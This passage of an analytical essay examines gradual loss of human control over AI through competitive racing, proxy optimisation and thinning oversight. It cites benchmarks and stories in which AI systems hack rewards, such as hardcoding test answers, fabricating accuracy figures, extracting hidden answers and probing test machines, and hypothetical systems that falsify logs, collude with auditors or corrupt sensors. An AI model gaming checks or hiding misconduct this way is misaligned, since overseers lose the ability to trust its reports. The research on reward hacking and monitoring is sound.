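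This is encouraging for sudden disasters that would ruin the firms themselves, but less so for a gradual loss of control. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 story and in the Production Web, the firms keep making money while people lose the ability to direct them. Fear of losing future profits would give these firms little reason to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems before release, because a cheater can build a longer lead before its rival responds. In the one-shot race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, complete ignorance reduces the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game is the better model for a series of deployments.

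Other recent models add market structure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But competition can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, while the chance to learn from a rival's experiments can make them wait too long.

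The article *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs, arguing that people overestimate what a winner would gain, and that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. Suppose that each early release in the table also caused an expected loss of 2 to the firm that made it. Releasing early would then earn 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 1 against a careless one, so both firms would do better to finish their checks. If 100 firms shared each loss equally, however, a firm would still gain by releasing early. The argument is therefore stronger for a country or company that expects to suffer much of the damage itself than for one firm among many.

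### Whether someone else takes the step

These models describe what a rational competitor would do. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch makes the stronger claim that if one competitor refuses to deploy a system, another will deploy it instead. That is why he can change who automates first in his retellings of the Production Web and still reach the same ending.

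Critch explains this by treating competitive pressure as a control loop, a process that corrects departures from a certain course, as a thermostat does with temperature. In a market, a firm that keeps slower human managers loses sales to faster rivals. Those rivals grow, and the firm either copies them or shrinks. Critch wants to reduce this pressure but says it is still unclear how much is tolerable.

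How fast the loop works depends on how much a firm loses by refusing to use AI. Suppose ten delivery companies each have a tenth of the market, and nine of them let AI set prices and routes. If the tenth refuses and loses half its business every year, it will have 1.25 percent of the market after three years. If it loses only 5 percent a year because enough customers prefer dealing with people, it will still have about 6 percent after ten years. In the second case, the company can hold out long enough for governments to act or for customers to see whether the automated firms are worse.

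*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule made all three devote the same smaller share of their computing power to research, the race would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. When one laboratory slows down without such a rule, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, so the benefit is much smaller. This supports a weaker version of Critch's claim, since one firm's restraint has some effect on the others.

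The precision of these numbers is misleading. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the calibration illustrative. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore doesn't show whether real laboratories race for this reason, only how strong the competition would have to be if they do.

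### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

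Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive gave TIME a similar explanation. It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

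The new policy keeps a narrower commitment. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make such a case and it can't yet match them. The first condition closely resembles the 2013 model, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still included an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

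This supports Critch less strongly than it appears to. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the company was responding to competition it expected, not to rivals that had taken over while it paused. The decision is also evidence only of what its leaders believed, or at least of how they justified themselves, since any company would rather blame its competitors than its own wish to grow.

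Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than rivalry when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the safeguards were more than one company could build alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

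The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. The policy's text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. The change in February is better evidence that voluntary promises give way under expected pressure than that no developer can stop. OpenAI, for one, reported pausing some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and by September the heads of several leading companies were supporting calls to slow down.

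### Ordinary firms are adopting AI more slowly

The Production Web also requires firms outside the AI industry to automate or lose business. Many are moving toward automation. *The state of AI in 2026*, an August report by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

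Adoption looks slower across the whole economy. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four years to reach half of all firms.

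Most firms therefore don't yet seem to face the choice in Critch's story, where those that refuse the software quickly fall behind. If AI gave companies a large advantage, more of them should be seeing it in their profits. But when every firm adopts the same tool, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, so profits may hardly change even though a firm that refused would lose money. Adoption surveys also group companies that use AI to draft emails with those that let it make decisions. To measure the pressure, researchers would have to compare the sales of similar firms that did and didn't delegate the same decisions.

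The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect slow adoption. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the spread of those products through society. That spread depends on how fast people and organisations can change their habits, rules and ways of working. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow AI adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

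If they are right, the roughly three years that Christiano's 2021 story allows for a complete transformation is far too short. A slower spread would give people time to notice problems and write rules, but it wouldn't change the incentives. A firm can take 20 years to hand over its decisions and still do so because its competitors did. The argument also applies less to AI developers, who can use their own systems without waiting for customers to reorganise, and to new companies, which have no old methods to replace.

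### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also make products safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled businesses that buy access to an AI model from one provider and compete for the same customers. One example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots that sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Because each agency ignores the profit its rivals lose, it generally spends more on safety than would be best for the agencies as a group.

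In the same model, the provider may spend too little on safety because the agencies' fees don't fully compensate it for the benefits of a safer system. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This limit matters because a travel agency soon hears from customers who got bad advice, but customers don't complain when its managers stop understanding the business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

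Safety standards can also spread between AI developers. Critch himself notes that some industries have had races to the top, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. Anthropic claims to have started such a race in AI. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its original policy, and that some companies later added filters against biological weapons like its own. Those companies may have been responding partly to public concern or the prospect of regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well these voluntary measures work over the long term.

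Cost may explain why these standards spread while Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic said it could introduce its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons unilaterally and at a reasonable cost to the business. A rival could copy them without falling behind. Stopping development would have cost far more, and the company would no longer promise to do so unless it was well ahead or its competitors were equally careful.

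## How measured goals come apart from what people want

Competition gives firms and governments a reason to hand decisions to AI, but they still have to decide what to train it for. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to train for. *What failure looks like* illustrates why with the example of convincing Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or predict Bob's reactions and search for a message that will persuade him.

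Suppose Bob wants to work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error isn't enough to help him, because he may feel well informed after hearing something false. Someone has to understand why an explanation should leave him better informed. Data still helps, but only people who understand the problem can tell what to learn from it.

Reported crime differs from actual crime in the same way, and an investor's wealth on paper differs from real control over resources. The measure is usually a decent guide at first, since money in an account normally buys things, but it may become less reliable as machines search through more ways to raise it.

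### Choosing the option with the best score

To see the effect of searching harder, suppose every possible strategy has a true value, and its score is that value plus an independent error. True values and errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The scores then have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. True value accounts for a fifth of the variance, so strategies with a given score have, on average, a true value of a fifth of that score.

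The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning strategy scores about 7.2 and has a true value of about 1.4. The best of a million draws is about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of 10.9 and a true value of 2.2.

The gap between score and true value has grown from 5.8 to 8.7, so anyone who trusts the score will be more disappointed. But the true value has also gone up, so someone with only this measure should still search the million options. An imperfect proxy therefore isn't enough to produce the catastrophe Christiano describes.

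### When a higher score stops helping

The benefit can disappear if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose one strategy in ten has an error above 10, one in a hundred has an error above 100, one in a thousand has an error above 1,000, and so on. Among 1,000 strategies, the largest error will usually exceed the next largest by hundreds of points. The true values still lie mostly between −3 and 3, so they almost never affect which strategy wins. The winner's true value is therefore about zero on average, the same as for a strategy picked at random, whereas a choice among only five strategies would have slightly favoured the better ones.

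Even then, people do no worse than they would by picking at random. The measure becomes harmful when a system can change the measurement directly. In the earlier example of a city that rewards its AI system for reducing reported crime, suppose the system directs 100 police officers. An officer on patrol prevents one crime a week, and so one report. An officer who frightens victims into silence prevents no crimes but eliminates three reports a week. A system that only knows about patrols will prevent 100 crimes a week. A more capable system that discovers intimidation will assign every officer to it. Reports will then fall by 300 a week, three times as much as under the first system, but the 100 crimes that patrols would have prevented will still happen.

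Researchers have studied this failure in language models for years. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models to score highly on a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how people would rate an answer. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters. As optimisation continued, the first reward model's ratings kept rising, but the larger model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

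*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising proxy score as a sign of over-optimisation when an independent assessment of the work falls at the same time. The example with normal errors wouldn't show this pattern, however wide the gap became, but an experiment in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) did. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, the proxy score levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and reached zero after two. The paper's own method held the true score above 0.51 throughout by keeping the model's changes close to those of another training run, but that run had to be one people already trusted.

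### Why the early repairs in the 2021 story don't last

The AI systems in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* manipulate the measurements they are judged by almost from the start. A financial adviser trained to increase a client's account balance puts the money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when they try to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, so it reports an excellent quarter that its revenue doesn't match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it and make everything look fine.

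People fix all three problems. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser's training now counts it as a heavy loss. There is enough data about past frauds for the systems to learn what fraud is and avoid plans that people would later recognise as fraudulent. When someone corrects an audit, the corrected figures replace the old ones and the factory's system receives a large penalty. Commanders check on the city with satellites and other indicators instead of relying on its communications.

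These repairs are improvements because the systems learn to treat today's account balance as evidence of what people will find next year, which is closer to what the client wanted. But each repair only adds more observations, or later ones, to the measure. The adviser's score now depends on whether anyone discovers a fraud as well as on the balance, so a fraud that nobody ever discovers still gets a perfect score. The same is true of a false audit that nobody corrects and a lost city that looks safe from every satellite.

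Suppose the adviser gains 10 points from a fraud and loses 100 if someone finds out. Fraud raises its expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 1 percent. Either penalty will deter a system that is bad at hiding things. A system that can reduce the chance of discovery to one in 10,000 will still gain from fraud under either one, and the larger penalty gives it more reason to work on concealment.

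To do more than extend the measure, people would have to anticipate a new kind of deception and find a way to detect it. In the story, their understanding develops too slowly to keep up with the automated economy. They also come to depend on AI systems to audit other AI systems. The eventual seizure of the sensors is the same failure on a much larger scale.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

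Competition can reward dishonesty directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different life stories, who chose between the messages.

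El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows that version's results on new material. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the trained model did no better than the original. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

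| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

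Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But most messages contained no deception, and the study's most striking figure, a 189 percent rise in social media disinformation, is a change from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, misleading sales claims increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Training for approval can therefore make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the audience.

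In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers had to choose based on the pitches. Real customers could return a case made of something else, and a retailer that trained its model on returns as well as sales would penalise the lie. The experiment thus resembles the 2021 story before the first repairs. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which shows that the sales gains weren't limited to simulated customers.

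A retailer has a financial reason to penalise its AI model for false claims, since returns cost it money. A political campaign has less reason to penalise a false claim that voters will discover only after the election. Some AI companies restrict the use of their models in political campaigns. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

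### AI systems that cheat on tests

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, because automated tests are a clear proxy for working software and researchers can keep a second set of tests hidden.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming projects. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. One project was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An early attempt produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another attempt stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and it passed 97 percent of the visible tests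 and none of the hidden ones. The search program picked the attempt with the table because it had the best visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that the agent was gaming the test. Adding visible tests that combined features helped in only some projects. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database project but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

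*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates deliberate cheating by altering programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by violating the instructions. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed this way 54 percent of the time, even though the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. The rate fell to 9 percent when the researchers gave it a way to flag the problem for a person and end the task. The same option changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

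Reward hacking is less common when a task can be done honestly, as most real tasks can. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that had both honest solutions and tempting shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts 0.6 percent of the time. It started from the same base model as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. Simple protections, such as restricting access to files and checking each step, reduced the average rate across all models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with almost no loss of honest performance.

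Stricter rules can also redirect cheating. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found that 21 of the models cheated. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But as in the 2021 story, the remaining cheating changed form, shifting from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test.

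Cheating also makes it harder to know how capable an AI system is. The research organisation METR (2026) estimates time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks. In one, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

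| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally uses the first method, but it didn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing systems.

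### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Christiano published *What failure looks like* before AI systems could sensibly discuss what someone meant by a request. A language model can now explain why frightening victims doesn't prevent crime. Developers also train these models on human and AI judgements of whether an answer is honest and helpful, which provide much richer feedback than a count of reported crimes. If a police department used such a model, the model might refuse to intimidate anyone, even if intimidation would improve the score.

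Some of the evidence supports this objection. The two Claude models had no recorded cheating on Thaman's standard tasks, and the stronger models in SpecBench had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a proxy that rewarded cheating, and most ordinary models didn't exploit it.

But an AI system can understand a goal without having been trained to pursue it. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the checker never opened the prediction model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. To invent those figures, it had to know what a good result would look like. The systems in the 2021 story likewise understand fraud well enough to predict what people will recognise as fraud.

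*Countdown-Code* shows how training can change what a model does with its knowledge. The researchers first trained some models on examples that included cheating, then rewarded them according to the faulty proxy. The models hardly cheated at the start of this stage, but learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps. Two of them cheated in more than 96 percent of cases in the final evaluation. Some models abandoned correct solutions and cheated instead, so a failure to understand the task can't explain the change.

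Richer feedback helps when its errors are independent of what the system does. In the selection example, if better feedback reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 2 to 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 strategies has a true value of about 2.9 instead of 1.4, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy available. But a system trained to please its raters can also find the answers that they overrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can fit its data well and still be a poor target, because training pushes the system toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake.

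Good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. When Thaman made honest solutions harder without adding new shortcuts, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0 to 1.2 percent. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across models is. This matters for scenarios of gradual loss of control because they involve work such as running an economy or planning a war, where honest success is hard to achieve and harder to verify.

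Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one in ImpossibleBench, and future models may well cheat less too. But METR warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The rate of detected cheating is also a measure, and training can lower it either by making models more honest or by making their cheating harder to find.

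## How human supervision thins out as work is delegated

Someone has to check an AI system's work to catch it gaming the measure it is judged by, and checking takes time. Critch has described how a company under competitive pressure might stop checking. In his scenario, the board of an automated firm meets regularly with its AI chief executive, and the board's comments keep the system close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the system to act without checking in. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law makes agreements between rivals harder.

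In this account, the system follows its instructions, nobody deceives anyone, and the board knows roughly what it is giving up. But the board doesn't know which decisions it would have corrected, because it no longer hears about them. If the firm grows faster after the meetings stop, the board will have figures for the growth but not for what it lost by ending them.

### From approving actions to trusting auditors

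A hypothetical retailer uses an AI system to buy its stock. At first a manager approves every order, but as the orders multiply, she reads only one in eight, chosen at random. If the system places a single disastrous order, she has a 12.5 percent chance of seeing it. If it makes the same mistake in 20 orders, she has a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. Random sampling can therefore miss a rare mistake, however harmful, even when it usually catches repeated ones.

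Later, the system bases its orders on forecasts that the manager can't follow, so she can no longer tell whether an order is sensible by reading it. She judges the system by sales, waste and complaints instead. Christiano argued in 2023 that people will also train AI systems by their results as they understand less of the work. He compared this to breeding an organism by selecting for how well it does, without looking at how it makes decisions. But results arrive only after any damage is done, and a system may be able to change how they look. In one of his examples, a system writes code that alters a computer's logs so that people who check later think the work went better than it did.

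The retailer then buys an AI auditor, and the manager reads its summaries. She can still test it by planting bad orders and counting how many it finds, but she can only plant the kinds she can think of. Eventually the orders may become so complicated that she can't tell whether an audit is sound.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a whole society ends up in her position. At first, AI watchdogs can explain why something is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. But a system trained to find alarming stories can always find one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell which are real and become numb to all of them. Investigators who take a factory apart find robots and components they don't understand, and they can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for. They have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

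Christiano expects AI systems to monitor each other in good futures too, and he doesn't think this is bad in itself. In his optimistic version, people depend on AI systems only once they have good reason to believe the systems wouldn't try to take over. The retailer's case is dangerous because she moves to the next stage whenever the previous one becomes too slow, whether or not she has that evidence.

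### When output grows faster than people can read

Suppose people at a firm read everything its AI systems produce. Output then doubles every four months, while the amount people can read stays the same. After a year there is eight times as much output, and they can read one eighth of it. After two years they can read one sixty-fourth.

The four-month doubling time is only an illustration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly that figure for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, not the amount of work they produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Doubling every four months would produce that increase in one year instead of about two.

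Better tools could change the result, but a tool that doubles people's reading speed offsets only four months of growth. To keep reading everything, people would need their reading speed to double every four months too.

Selective review could help more, since most work is harmless. Suppose the firm's systems make 1,000 changes in a month, 10 of them dangerous, and people can read 125. If they choose at random, they will see one or two of the dangerous ones. If a screening program flags 100 changes that include nine of the ten, people can read all 100 and catch those nine. They can then read 25 of the 900 changes the program passed, which gives them about a 3 percent chance of finding the tenth. Selective review can therefore make up for a large shortage of readers, as long as the program's mistakes are rare or minor.

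The example also assumes that each piece of work takes as long to check as before, but it may take longer. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, notes that academic reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful research, which was reasonable when good writing took effort. Now a single author can generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and the quality of the prose no longer helps reviewers sort them. Kostakos expects that AI systems will eventually both write and review papers.

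### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies are a good place to study how supervision thins out, because they record who wrote and who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) from January 2024 to April 2026.

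| | Before the change | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged into the company's code | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before the change, it had about 310 afterwards, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

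Human supervision declined mainly because there was much more to review, not because reviewers were more lenient with AI-written changes. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, and the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to get from a first review to a merge. Late in the study, the company also began letting an AI system approve some changes by itself.

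This doesn't seem to have caused an obvious fall in quality at the company. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This is some evidence that people had been reviewing more than they needed to, or that the AI reviewers were good enough to replace them. But the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality once the company has changed how it decides what to merge, and counts of undone changes miss many defects and outages, as well as code that is hard to maintain. We also can't tell what would happen elsewhere from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

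### Whether reviewers still look

A person's name on an approval doesn't show that the person checked anything. They may have approved the work because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 20 percent of serious faults, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 4 percent. If the person properly checks only half of the changes the AI reviewer has passed and approves the rest unchecked, the two together miss 12 percent. If the person always defers, they miss 20 percent, and human approval adds nothing. Officers who approve targets proposed by an AI system can come to defer in the same way.

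At the company in the code review study, the typical reviewer consistently commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. He et al. cite older research warning that people rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with it. But approving code without comment doesn't prove automation bias, since the reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give some reviewers faulty AI advice and compare their mistakes with those of reviewers who got no advice.

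People don't always defer to AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people who took part in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI research conference. More than half found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 percent said that one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. Almost half thought that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. These answers are self-reported, and people may not notice when they have been influenced. The conference also kept its human reviews, so people could compare the AI reviews with them, whereas a manager who gets only an AI auditor's summary has nothing to compare it with.

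### How far delegation has gone at Anthropic

AI developers have delegated more work to AI than most firms have. Anthropic reports that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity over quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

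An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go into Anthropic's code. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer improves supervision, though it would still have missed most of them. Anthropic says that human code review has nevertheless become a new bottleneck.

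The company also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, including on the hardest tasks. Claude's work may have improved, people may be looking less closely, or both. Claude's separately measured success rate on these tasks has risen, but another copy of Claude decides what counts as success. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

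In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area it measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the index behind these figures as a prototype based on internal records such as Slack messages.

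About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines what the agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

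This is the retailer's fourth stage, in which automated auditors choose what people see. In one respect, these agents are supervised more closely than people usually are, since few employers have ever checked every action of their human staff. But the low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping up with its speed, and they propose measures that would. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

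### Owners already rely on experts they can't follow

Few patients can check a surgeon's work, and few shareholders could run the companies they own. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who knows more, or whose actions the principal can't fully observe, and the agent can exploit this to serve its own interests. In ordinary life the losses are usually limited, because principals tie pay to results, ask for second opinions, sue for fraud or hire someone else. On this view, people could also hand work to AI systems they don't understand and still benefit.

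Suppose a business earns 150 a year with an honest adviser and would earn 100 without one. A dishonest adviser can take up to 50 before the owner would do better without him. An owner who can read the accounts can limit the damage.

But the limit depends on what the owner can do instead. If the business has let go of everyone who knew how to run it, it might earn only 20 without the adviser, who could then take up to 130. The limit also depends on the owner being able to trust the accounts, because an AI system that can falsify its results can hide how much it takes.

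Human experts also work among other people who understand what they do, so a patient who doubts a surgeon can ask another surgeon. Christiano accepts that most people already have little idea how a warehouse or a data centre works and trust that somebody else does. But he expects a world in which no person really understands most important activities. An owner who doubts an AI system may then only be able to ask another AI system.

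That second opinion is much less useful if both systems make the same mistakes. Three auditors that each miss 20 percent of serious faults will all miss the same fault only 0.8 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if their blind spots are identical. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9 percent of comparisons, against 3.4 percent for human reviewers. This suggests that three AI auditors provide less than three independent checks, although it doesn't directly measure shared blind spots, since two good reviewers may notice the same real fault.

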